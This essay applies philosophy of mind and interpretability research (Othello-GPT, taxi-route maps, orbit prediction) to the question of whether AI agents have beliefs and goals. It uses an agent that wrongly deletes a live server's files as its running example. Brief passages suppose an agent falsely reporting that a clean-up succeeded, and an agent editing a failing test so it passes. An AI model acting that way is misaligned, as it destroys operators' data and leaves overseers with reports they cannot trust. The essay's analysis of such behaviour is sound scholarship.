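Chalmers offers a way to explain AI systems without first settling whether they have minds. He argues that we need to identify a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case, as well as the concepts active inside it. The concepts "delete" and "live server" could both be active in an agent that was about to delete the live server's files and in one that had just ruled it out, so an engineer also needs to know whether the agent treats the deletion as a goal, a fact or a possibility.

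Because "belief" and "desire" suggest a mind, Chalmers recommends looking for generalised propositional attitudes, a broader category that includes goals, probabilities and map-like representations. A thermostat might represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of getting it to 70. His long-term aim is "thought logging", or recording all of an AI system's most relevant attitudes over time. Unlike Davidson's interpreter, researchers could use the system's internal mechanisms as well as its behaviour to identify these attitudes.

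*How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (DeVita, 2026) discusses Chalmers's related proposal that a system has "quasi-beliefs" if we can make sense of its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it. DeVita objects that such explanations are hollow because they use psychological vocabulary without implying that the system has any psychology. That might disappoint a cognitive scientist, but it doesn't matter to an operator who only wants to know what an agent will do next. As Dennett pointed out in 1971, the prediction is the same whether or not we call the system's states beliefs.

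### Thermostats, clams and lightning

Dennett accepts that the intentional stance works for thermostats, and for clams, which can be described as staying shut until they are convinced that danger has passed. It even worked for an electrician who told him that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Hardly anyone would conclude that lightning wants anything. If interpretationism implies that it does, we learn almost nothing from being told that an AI agent wants something.

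*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a "unity condition", which sets a stricter test for attributing mental states to a system. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all this behaviour and nothing else, so we learn something by saying that the animal wants food. A thermostat, by contrast, has one simple mechanism that explains everything it does. An agent that frees disk space by compressing files, deleting logs or moving data, as the situation requires, is more like the animal.

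The condition doesn't set an exact boundary, but perhaps it doesn't need to. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) argues that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to demand a definition that works in every situation. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* likewise proposes treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence. A chess computer's "beliefs" concern only chess, whereas a language model's belief-like states cover almost any subject and can combine to produce new conclusions.

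### When the answer depends on the wording

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, because a slight change to a prompt can make a model behave very differently. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

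An agent should become more careful if a prompt mentions customer data, as a person would. The difficulty comes from changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter, such as reordering two sentences. If the agent then deletes files it would otherwise have kept, no sensible combination of beliefs and desires explains both results.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible replies. The first is that every session creates a new agent with its own beliefs and goals. This might let us keep attributing beliefs, but an operator's records would then describe other agents' behaviour, and would be useful only if the new agent resembled them. The second is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and often says things it doesn't believe. An agent that wanted to please the engineer might then tell her that a clean-up had succeeded whether or not it had.

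Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise the further possibility that models accept things without believing them. A barrister may accept for a trial that her client is innocent, and argue accordingly, without being willing to bet her house on it. An agent might likewise accept that it was on the test server because the task description stated it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with the stakes. Researchers can distinguish them only by observing a system in many contexts and changing the evidence and the stakes.

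### The shopkeeper and the actor

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a Victorian shopkeeper. We can predict many of its answers by assuming that the shopkeeper believes Victoria is on the throne, but it doesn't follow that the chatbot believes this. The belief may belong only to the character, much as a reader can predict what Sherlock Holmes will do although Holmes doesn't exist.

An interpretationist can answer that attributing beliefs to the shopkeeper works only while the game lasts. If the user ends the game and asks who reigns now, we can predict the answer better by supposing that the system has information about the present monarch and was playing a part. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* argues that role-play normally requires an actor with real beliefs and intentions, and that it is hard to explain how models take in new information and cooperate with other agents without attributing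 something similar to the models. Training on human writing may explain much of a character's coherence, but less of how an agent responds to an error message that nobody has seen before.

What a character says can still mislead an interpreter. When Anthropic had a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run a vending-machine business in its offices, the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It had no body, so an interpreter would have predicted its behaviour better from its abilities than from its statements.

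### Trust within a tested range

Interpretationism supports one kind of trust. If attributing certain beliefs and aims to an agent has predicted its behaviour well, an operator can expect it to keep doing so in similar situations. Suppose the agent in the server example had already done 300 clean-up jobs and deleted only the right files each time. If those jobs were a fair sample, the engineer could be about 95% confident that the agent goes wrong in fewer than 1% of such jobs.

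But the settings file may have contained the right address in all 300 cases. If so, two attributions fit the record equally well: the agent aimed to delete old files on the test server, or it aimed to delete old files on whatever machine the settings file led to. The agent would behave differently under these two aims only if the address were wrong, so the 300 successes are no evidence about which attribution is correct.

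To find out, the engineer could build a harmless copy of the live server, give the agent the wrong address again, and put the live server's name in the login message. She could then vary the wording of the task, where the name appears, and how important the files are. If the agent nearly always noticed the name and stopped, the best explanation of the accident would be that it meant to act on the test server and falsely believed it was connected to that server. That belief would have the kind of origin Dennett describes, since the agent had correct information about what the engineer wanted and which address the file contained. Its plan would have been about the test server but wrong about where its commands would go.

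If the agent processed the name and deleted the files anyway, this explanation would fail, and a better one would be that the agent aimed to clear whatever machine it reached. If the agent stopped under one wording but continued under another with the same meaning, no attribution would explain its behaviour well, and an interpretationist should say there may be no fact about which server the plan concerned. The operator could still rely on the agent under the wordings that had worked, but would have little reason to expect the same result from a new one.

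## The case that thinking of the world requires caring whether one has it right

If the agent read the live server's name in a login message and deleted the files anyway, an engineer might say it didn't care which machine it was on. The philosopher John Haugeland thought this kind of caring is necessary for thinking about anything. He argued that thoughts have original intentionality only if somebody is committed to getting things right.

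### How a sighting can be a mistake

In a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland said that asking how anything can be about anything is ultimately the same as asking how anyone can be right or wrong about things, where the answer depends on the things themselves. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical discussion of Haugeland's book *Having Thought*, explains his answer with an example. Someone sees an animal in the distance and takes it for a deer. When she gets closer, she sees a cow and concludes that she was wrong the first time. The two sightings conflict only because she also accepts that deer don't turn into cows. Otherwise, the deer might have turned into a cow. She has to be committed to this belief, because if she gave it up whenever two sightings clashed with it, she would never have grounds for calling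 a sighting mistaken.

Agreement with other people is no substitute for this. If everyone in a village started bowing as a greeting, bowing would be the right greeting there. But they could all agree that the animal on the hill was a deer and still be wrong. Haugeland thinks any account of objectivity that rules out such shared mistakes has a fatal flaw.

In the server example, the instruction named the test server, and the login message might have shown the live server's name. The two names conflict only for someone who accepts that one machine can't be both. An agent could write "connected to the live server" on one line and "deleting test files" on the next. If it didn't treat the two lines as a problem, then on Haugeland's view it had no standard of its own by which either line was a mistake, and it had broken only the engineer's standards.

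Haugeland illustrates this with science. When an experiment contradicts a theory, scientists look for the faulty instrument or the wrong assumption, and he says that someone who "didn't give a damn" about such conflicts couldn't be a scientist. He calls this concern for resolving conflicts ordinary responsibility. Occasionally nothing resolves the conflict, and scientists have to consider giving up the whole theory. He thinks a willingness to do this is also necessary, at least sometimes and in some people. An engineer shows ordinary responsibility when she sees the wrong name and traces it to the settings file. She would need the more radical kind if the two servers turned out to share a disk. Checking addresses more carefully wouldn't help her then, because her mistake would be assuming that she could delete files on one server without affecting the other.

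*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that Haugeland treats these basic commitments like the rules of chess. Players can stop playing chess, but they can't discover that its rules are false. If all cats turned out to be robots, Haugeland's account seems to imply that there had never been any cats, when it is more natural to say that we had been wrong about what cats are. This is a good objection, and it makes Haugeland's requirement easier to meet. If the basic commitments are beliefs that could be false, being committed to one may only mean not giving it up without strong evidence. Animals and machines might do that to some degree.

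Haugeland was "quite confident" that computers couldn't take responsibility. He answered Searle's Chinese room argument with the systems reply, so his reason was different from Searle's. He thought that people can refuse to follow a rule, but a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. One could reply that a person who refuses out of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule. Haugeland called this "absurd, and even vile", which isn't an argument against it. He would probably say that a language model that declines a user's request is still doing what it was told, because developers trained it to decline some requests.

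### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University of Toronto, developed Haugeland's idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes two kinds of intelligence, reckoning and judgment. In a passage quoted in Keer's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), he describes reckoning as the manipulation of representations by a system that can't itself understand what they are about or hold them to account. People can interpret what the system does, but it doesn't engage with whether the world is as its representations show it. Smith's *Reckoning and Judgment* defines judgment as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and appropriate to the situation.

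Smith thought highly of reckoning and expected it to change the world. He thought neural networks did it much better than older programs because they don't begin with a fixed list of categories. A network that reads X-rays can retain the density, contrast and shape of a tumour along with the label "cancer". But he thought both kinds of system only reckon, and he feared people would use them for work that needs judgment.

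As Keer points out, "judgment" covers a lot. It includes the fairly specific ability to tell an object from a description of it, but Smith says it also involves wisdom, prudence and even virtue. The virtues seem to be separate from aboutness, since an agent could know which server it was on and still be unwise about what to delete. Smith's more specific requirements are the relevant ones here.

### Is this really the test machine?

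Smith requires a system to be directed at the world itself and not only at the representations it receives. The agent received a list of files. If it was directed only at the list, its task was finished when every old file on the list was gone. If it was directed at the server, the list was evidence about the server, and might have been out of date or have come from another machine. Smith says that a system with judgment defers to the world, correcting its representation when the two disagree.

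To think of the world, a system must also be able to tell a thing from a representation of it. Smith imagines a user who tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it does, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the trickster's stick and can't understand that anything has changed, because it can't distinguish "what is in the drive" from the particular stick that was there. The agent made a similar error if all it had was the description "the machine at the address in the settings file", because the live server fitted that description.

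A person might not notice the swap either, if the sticks looked the same. A programmer could easily make the computer check the stick's serial number, but the trickster could copy that too. The user would still understand that the file could be on the wrong stick, even if she couldn't find out. So Smith must be asking that the system understand that any description could fit the wrong thing, not that it detect every swap. An agent that understood this would look for a second way to identify the server if it learned that the first was unreliable.

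The third requirement is to distinguish the actual from the possible and the impossible. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, Smith considers what he would do if the coffee cup in front of him seemed to jump two inches into the air. He wouldn't believe it, because cups don't jump by themselves. He would treat the appearance as evidence of a mistake and look for the mistake, suspecting that he had blinked, that somebody had knocked the desk, or that there was an earthquake.

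Suppose customers can't reach the test server, but the agent finds a customer's booking there dated two minutes ago. A careful engineer would wonder whether a colleague had just copied some data over, whether the clock was wrong, or whether she was on another machine. To do the same, the agent would have to treat "this is the test server" as one possibility among several, and recognise that a customer couldn't have made a booking on the test server. Otherwise it would treat the booking as just another dated record. Smith doubts that any list of instructions could cover all such cases. He compares an agent relying on such a list to a child who lets a catastrophe happen and then protests, "But I did everything you said!"

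Finally, Smith says that the system must be vulnerable to real threats and must care about what it is thinking about. According to *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute to him, he held that the difference between right and wrong has to matter to the system itself, and that most computers represent the world in ways that matter only to us. If the agent deletes the customers' records, the engineer may lose her job and the company may close, but the agent loses nothing. A mistake like this during training might have changed its weights, but one made after deployment needn't change it at all.

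This last requirement is the most questionable. People often care about things that can't hurt them, as when someone takes trouble over a stranger's lost phone, and people with a lot to lose can be careless. Smith could reply that a person can care about a stranger's phone only because she is the sort of creature to whom things matter. Lecture notes from Lancaster University attribute a similar thought to Haugeland, that computers have no sense of self and so no sense that an experience has enlarged or diminished them. But these points concern what a system must be like to care about anything, and it is a further claim that a system must care to have thoughts about a server.

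### Indifference to truth

A weaker charge is that language models are indifferent to whether what they produce is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter, in the passage from Frankfurt quoted by Language Log, may say true things but misrepresents what he is up to. Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's falsehoods are bullshit, not lies or hallucinations, because its designers made it to produce text that looks as if it could be true or false, without concern for which. They distinguish two ways a model might be a bullshitter and say that ChatGPT clearly fits at least one.

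*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent. This is a good reply to the claim that a model is trying to deceive people about what it is doing. It is a weaker reply to the claim that a model is indifferent to the truth, since a stopped clock is indifferent to the time without trying to deceive anybody.

The charge was about the models of its time, and one argument for it is weaker now. In a *Correction* to the paper, Hicks and colleagues say that connecting a model to a database doesn't help, because if developers train the model on the database, the words in it only affect the probability of the next word. Present agents can look things up while they work. What they find still affects them by changing probabilities, but evidence can guide an agent in that way. If an agent would go ahead with the deletion 95 times out of 100,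 but only once in 100 when the login message shows the live server's name, it isn't indifferent to which server it is on. The same agent might still report, without checking, that a clean-up had succeeded, so it makes more sense now to ask about indifference for each kind of output than for a whole system.

Some writers still make the general claim. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes human judgment as a commitment directed at the world that has consequences for people's livelihoods and relationships. It describes a model's judgment as merely a linguistic prediction, which the model can defend only by generating more plausible text. But an AI agent can also defend a judgment by running a command and showing the result.

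### Whether checking is enough

Two agents might both notice the name of the live server, stop, look for an explanation, and tell the engineer what they found, even if only one of them cares about the customers' records. It is hard to see why only that agent could have been thinking of the server.

Haugeland argued that someone who drops her standards whenever they cause trouble can't make mistakes. That shows only that a thinker must treat conflicts as problems, keep her standards unless she has good reason to revise them, and keep looking until she resolves the conflicts. An agent could be disposed to do all this without caring in any richer sense. The philosopher Josefa Toribio also allows for error without responsibility. She distinguishes malfunction from "mindless misrepresentation", in which a system works normally but gets something wrong without being responsible for it, and from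 "cognitive error", in which the system is responsible. An agent whose working memory became corrupted would have malfunctioned. If it worked normally but classified the live server as the test server, it would at least have mindlessly misrepresented the server, and even a mindless misrepresentation is about something.

In the interview, Haugeland claims that responsibility is necessary for the kind of original intentionality that, so far as we know, only humans have. That claim allows for simpler kinds, so he may not have needed to disagree.

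Lemelin (2025) would probably reject the comparison between the two agents. In *Haugeland's understanding*, he argues that care and responsibility make understanding possible, and he opposes theories on which understanding is built up by adding one ability to another. On this view, caring would change the checking itself, so the two agents wouldn't be doing the same thing. But then they should differ in how they behave or work. If they don't, "care" explains no more than Searle's "causal powers" did.

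An agent that cared would probably behave differently from one that only ran a fixed check. A fixed check covers only the errors its programmer thought of. If the approved list of addresses contained the live server by mistake, the agent would pass the check and delete the records. Somebody who cared about the records would look at other signs, even if nobody had asked her to and it took longer. If "caring" means checking in this persistent and open-ended way, an agent can do it to a greater or lesser degree, and there is a good case that thinking about the world well requires it, though thinking about the world badly requires much less.

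### Does caring require consciousness?

If caring about the records means feeling alarmed at the prospect of losing them, then only a conscious system can care about them. Haugeland's position would then have much the same result as Searle's, and anyone who doubted that language models were conscious would also have to doubt that they could think about a server.

Commitment doesn't seem to be a feeling. A surgeon who counts her instruments before closing a wound is committed to leaving nothing inside the patient, even if she is thinking about lunch. Haugeland speaks mostly of commitment and responsibility, which suggests he had something like this in mind. Smith is harder to interpret. He wants judgment to be dispassionate, but he also wants truth to matter to the system, and it isn't clear how anything could matter to a system that had no experience. Having something at stake isn't enough,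 since a bacterium can die but presumably nothing matters to it in the sense Smith needs.

Smith also says that a system can't take an object to be an object unless it takes itself to be a knower. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* concludes that chatbots talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake. Part of this requirement looks achievable without consciousness. An agent has to represent that its own information might be wrong in order to ask whether it is on the right machine, and nothing obviously prevents an unconscious system from doing that. So Smith's first three requirements don't seem to require consciousness. The fourth does if "mattering" means more than a disposition to protect something.

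### Agents that run their own tests

Coding agents already do some of what Smith asks. Suppose an agent writes a program to find files older than ninety days and tests it on a few examples, and the program misses half of them. The agent reads the output, discovers that it had assumed the month came before the day, and corrects the program. It has revised its expectation of how the program would behave because the program behaved differently. This is a limited form of deferring to the world, and it partly meets the first requirement. A simple script that repeats a command until it succeeds does less, because it has no expectation to revise.

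Whether the agent can tell a thing from its representation depends on what it does when the tests pass. A test represents what the program should do, and it can be wrong. An agent could make a failing test pass by editing the test, without improving the program. If it did this, or if it always stopped as soon as the tests passed, it would be treating the test result as the goal. An agent that said it suspected a test was wrong, even though the test was passing, would be much closer to meeting Smith's second requirement.

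Self-correction is also weak evidence that an agent would notice something impossible. When there is an error message, the agent doesn't have to work out for itself that something has gone wrong. The recent booking on the test server is harder because there is no error message. The agent has to notice that the booking shouldn't be there, and a long record of fixing failed tests doesn't show that it would.

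Tests can't show whether anything is at stake for an agent. It may correct its program because training favoured agents that did, and the correction would look the same whether or not anything mattered to it. An engineer can test the other requirements, though. On a harmless copy of the live server, she could change the login message to show the test server's name and leave the recent bookings in place. An agent that relied on the name alone would delete the files. One that noticed the bookings and asked whether this was really the test machine would have met Smith's first three requirements in that case.

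## What has been found inside models

Suppose an agent notices recent bookings on what should be a test server, and stops. It may have worked out that it was on the wrong machine, or it may have learned in training to stop whenever it reads today's date. Both explanations predict the same behaviour. Researchers can sometimes tell them apart by examining the network, because they can record any number it computes and change that number while the network is running.

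### Probes and interventions

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a feature of the input from these activations. Millière and Buckner use the example of grammatical number. Researchers record a model's activations for many sentences, label them by whether the subject is singular, train the probe on them, and then test it on new sentences. If the probe does well, the activations carry information about whether the subject is singular.

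But the model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. For example, the activations probably carry information about the first letter of the sentence, because they are computed from its words, yet the choice between "is" and "are" doesn't depend on that letter. A complicated probe can also calculate a feature itself from information that the model never combines. A successful probe therefore shows only that somebody could extract the feature from the activations.

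Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by changing its activations and checking whether its behaviour changes as they would expect if the feature represented what they think it does. In an experiment cited by Millière and Buckner, Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased a model's information about grammatical number, which made it worse at matching verbs to subjects.

Showing that a model misrepresents something requires a further test. Suppose a model writes "The key to the cabinets are". If the probe classifies the subject as plural, researchers can change only the part of the activations that the probe reads until it classifies the subject as singular. If the model then writes "is", its mistake probably came from a state that misrepresented the subject as plural. Millière and Buckner treat this as fallible evidence, because only a theory of content can establish what the state was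 supposed to track.

### The Othello board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network received only lists of moves, written as square names such as "C5", without the rules or any description of a board. It had to predict a legal next move.

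After the network was trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which add up weighted activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time on the trained network, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time on the trained network, but about 26% of the time on the random one. Training had evidently put information about the board into the activations.

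Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's reading of a single square switched, say from white to black. If the altered board had eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that were missing. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never seen moves leading to such a board, so it can't have been recalling what usually came next.

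These results support both the information condition and the use condition. They also suggest how such a state could be wrong, since the altered network chose moves that were legal on a board that didn't exist. But the researchers created that mistake, so the experiment doesn't show that the network's own rare illegal moves came from errors about the board.

Li and colleagues inferred that the network encoded the board in a complicated, nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler, linear encoding. The rule for legal moves is the same for both players with the colours swapped, and the network encoded each disc as belonging either to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were up to 99.6% accurate. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's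 owner just by adding a fixed direction to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. The earlier linear probes had failed because Li and colleagues trained them on colours, so a failed probe is poor evidence that a network lacks the information.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board with an unsupervised method, and found that the features were very similar across models. This makes it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one network, though it doesn't show whether the models use what they encode.

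Nanda and colleagues also noticed that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, more of the empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut might find them without working out who owns every disc. Altering the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, which suggests that it uses more than one method. Millière and Buckner report that later work by jylin04 and others (2024) found no single compact procedure for working out the board, but a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined results are usually right.

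That finding describes how the network works out the state of the board, and the network may still use the result to choose its moves. But unusual positions are riskier, because several local rules that are reliable in ordinary games could all fail at once.

### Maps of space and time

Models trained on ordinary writing are closer to the systems people use. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark applied linear probes to Meta's Llama-2. They found features for latitude, longitude and particular historical periods, as Beckmann and Queloz report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

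This is evidence for the information condition. But writing contains a lot of geography, perhaps because people often mention neighbouring places together. Louwerse and Benesh, whom *Language Models Represent Space and Time* cites, argued in 2012 that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. A model trained on the novel might therefore yield a decent map of a place that doesn't exist. A model's internal match with the world may be a by-product of its match with the text, a difficulty Williams also raised about colour words.

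Researchers could test whether a model uses its map by changing the map. If they altered the activations for Lisbon to place it in Norway, and the model then predicted that Lisbon had cold winters and was a long journey from Madrid, the map would be affecting its answers. But the same experiment might also work with a town in Middle-earth, so it wouldn't show whether the map was about the Earth or about what people write.

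### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route was a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with some random variation, and a third on routes with turns chosen at random. All three predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

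Vafa and colleagues argue that predicting legal moves is too easy a test. They imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would still make a legal choice in more than 99% of positions.

Two stricter tests compare the continuations that a network allows after different routes. A network allows a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should allow the same continuations after both, because what a taxi can do next doesn't depend on how it got there. The compression score measures how well the network meets this requirement. If the two routes leave the taxi in different situations, some continuations will be possible after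 one but not the other, and the distinction score measures the share of these that the network identifies correctly. A perfect map would score 1 on both. The network trained on random routes scored 1.00 on distinction but only 0.50 on compression, and the other networks did badly on both.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-route network's journeys. The map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that Manhattan doesn't have. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the network's mistakes weren't just random.

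Vafa and colleagues tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal turn. The network trained on random routes produced valid journeys 99% of the time without detours and 97% when they replaced half its turns, but only 74% when they replaced three quarters. The networks trained on shortest routes did much worse with detours. They concluded that all the networks had incoherent maps, which failed once the taxi left its usual routes.

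### The right map and the wrong corner

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas challenged this conclusion with a new analysis of the random-route network in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They found a distinct pattern of activations for almost every intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90% accuracy, that the taxi was there.

They tested whether the network used these patterns by "teleporting" the taxi. Suppose it is at intersection X, one move west of its destination, and intersection T is one move south of it. Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the pattern for X from the activations and added the pattern for T:

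h → h + 1.5u(T) − 1.5u(X)

Here h stands for the activations and u for an intersection's pattern. If the network relies on the pattern to track the taxi's location, it should now choose north instead of east. In 93% of 200 such cases, it chose the move that would have reached the destination from T. It never chose that move without the change, and it did so in only 8% of cases when the change used patterns for random intersections.

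The network also encoded the direction of the destination, in what Beckmann and colleagues call a "goal compass". When they removed this compass, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. Streets were harder to recover than intersections. When they inserted one intersection's pattern and gave the network a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6% of streets.

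Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad routes to the network losing track of the taxi's position on a good map. The network's patterns for more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of the activation space, so they overlap. During a long journey that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The network then outputs a turn that may be legal at that other intersection but is illegal where the taxi is. Such situations made up 0.1% of positions in training, but 5.4% in the test that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map.

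Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing genuine error. In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the strongest pattern belonged to an intersection with different available turns from the taxi's actual one, and removing that pattern cut the probability of an illegal move by roughly 55%. When Beckmann and colleagues also strengthened the correct intersection's pattern after every turn, the share of ordinary test journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success in a severe detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. If training gave these patterns the function of tracking the taxi's location, then the network misrepresented where the taxi was, and this caused some of its wrong turns.

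The explanation is incomplete, since more than a quarter of the severe detour journeys still failed after the correction. It is also evidence of a good map only in the network trained on random routes. The next table combines the scores from Vafa and colleagues with two measurements by Beckmann and colleagues. The first is the share of intersections that Beckmann's team could identify reliably from the activations. The second is the success rate in the severe detour test, which often forced the network to take the turn it ranked lowest.

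| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Intersections identified | Success with severe detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with variation | 0.05 | 0.24 | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.6% | 63.1% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97% of the time on ordinary journeys between new pairs of points. Testing only those journeys would not have revealed how poor its map was. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with Othello. The network trained on random games did well on both stricter tests and kept making almost perfect moves after detours, whereas one trained on championship games failed immediately. Experts and efficient drivers avoid most possible situations, so their records give a network little information about those situations.

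The design of the network also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers substantially improved performance on the taxi task, but widening each layer hardly helped. Beckmann and colleagues found that a narrower network with the same number of layers had a map of similar quality but lost track of its position about a third as often. How reliably a network uses its map therefore depends only partly on the map's quality.

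### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has also learned Newton's laws. Kepler could predict the planets' positions by treating their orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Newton later explained these orbits with a force that also applies to many other things.

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting suns and trained a network to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. They then tested its inductive bias, which is the kind of pattern a learner tends to assume when a small amount of data fits many patterns. For instance, most people who see 2, 4 and 6 guess that 8 comes next, although other rules fit too.

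In Newtonian mechanics, how the planets move next depends on their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network used these quantities to make its predictions, it should also use them to generalise when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which each answer was a simple function of these quantities, trained the network further on each, and compared it with an "oracle" that received the true quantities. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

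They also trained it further to predict gravitational force. Newton's law is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. Doubling the distance therefore reduces the force to a quarter. Even after seeing 1% of the true forces for our solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. Vafa and colleagues next trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five different samples and got five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the formulas left out distance altogether. When they did the same with the oracle, they recovered the correct law every time.

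The result is good evidence that very accurate prediction needn't produce knowledge that carries over to a new task. It is weaker evidence about how the network predicts orbits, because the test measures what the network learns easily from new data. The network also had little need to calculate forces in the original task, because Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets, so an ellipse was enough to predict each orbit. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the strength of the force is hard to work out from positions alone. The oracle had an advantage here because it was given the masses. Still, these difficulties don't explain why so many of the formulas didn't include distance, which the network could have calculated from the positions.

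The same method gave poor results for Othello. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on a new task, then tested whether they gave the same answer for move lists that led to the same board, and different answers for move lists that led to different boards. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second, while one with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The networks trained on Othello tended to treat two boards alike if both boards allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to write out the board, the result often had discs of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board.

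This seems to conflict with the nearly perfect accuracy of probes for the Othello board. The most likely explanation is that a network can encode the board and use it to predict moves, yet not rely on it after further training on a different task. Probes and interventions test the network on the task it already does, so they can't replace a test on the new one.

### Changing what the network assumes

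Another group got a different result by changing how a network learns about orbits. *From Kepler to Newton*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that Vafa and colleagues' network lacked a few simple assumptions about the physical world.

One problem was that they divided each position coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so two neighbouring bins were as unrelated as two random words until the network learned otherwise. In the 2026 paper, the network instead predicts positions as continuous numbers, so nearby places start out with similar representations. It is also trained to correct small errors in the earlier positions, so its predictions remain stable when the data are noisy.

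With these two changes, the network learned a Keplerian model, which predicts an orbit by fitting an ellipse to it. When the researchers also made it focus on recent positions, it learned a Newtonian model and calculated gravitational forces. This makes sense because fitting an ellipse requires a long stretch of the orbit, while the next position can be calculated from the force on the planet and its current position and velocity.

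So the failure that Vafa and colleagues found isn't inevitable for transformers or for learning from sequences. They had also tried continuous coordinates, but kept the bins because these gave better predictions. The two outcomes also show that a network without Newton's law may still have a model of the world. A network that tracks the shape of an orbit could meet both the information condition and the use condition for that shape, although its knowledge would be little help with a rocket that fires its engine.

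The researchers knew which law they wanted the network to learn, so they could choose assumptions that suited it. It is much harder to say what a software agent should assume about servers, customers and companies. Concentrating on recent events helps a network learn gravity, but an agent also has to remember an instruction it received three hours ago.

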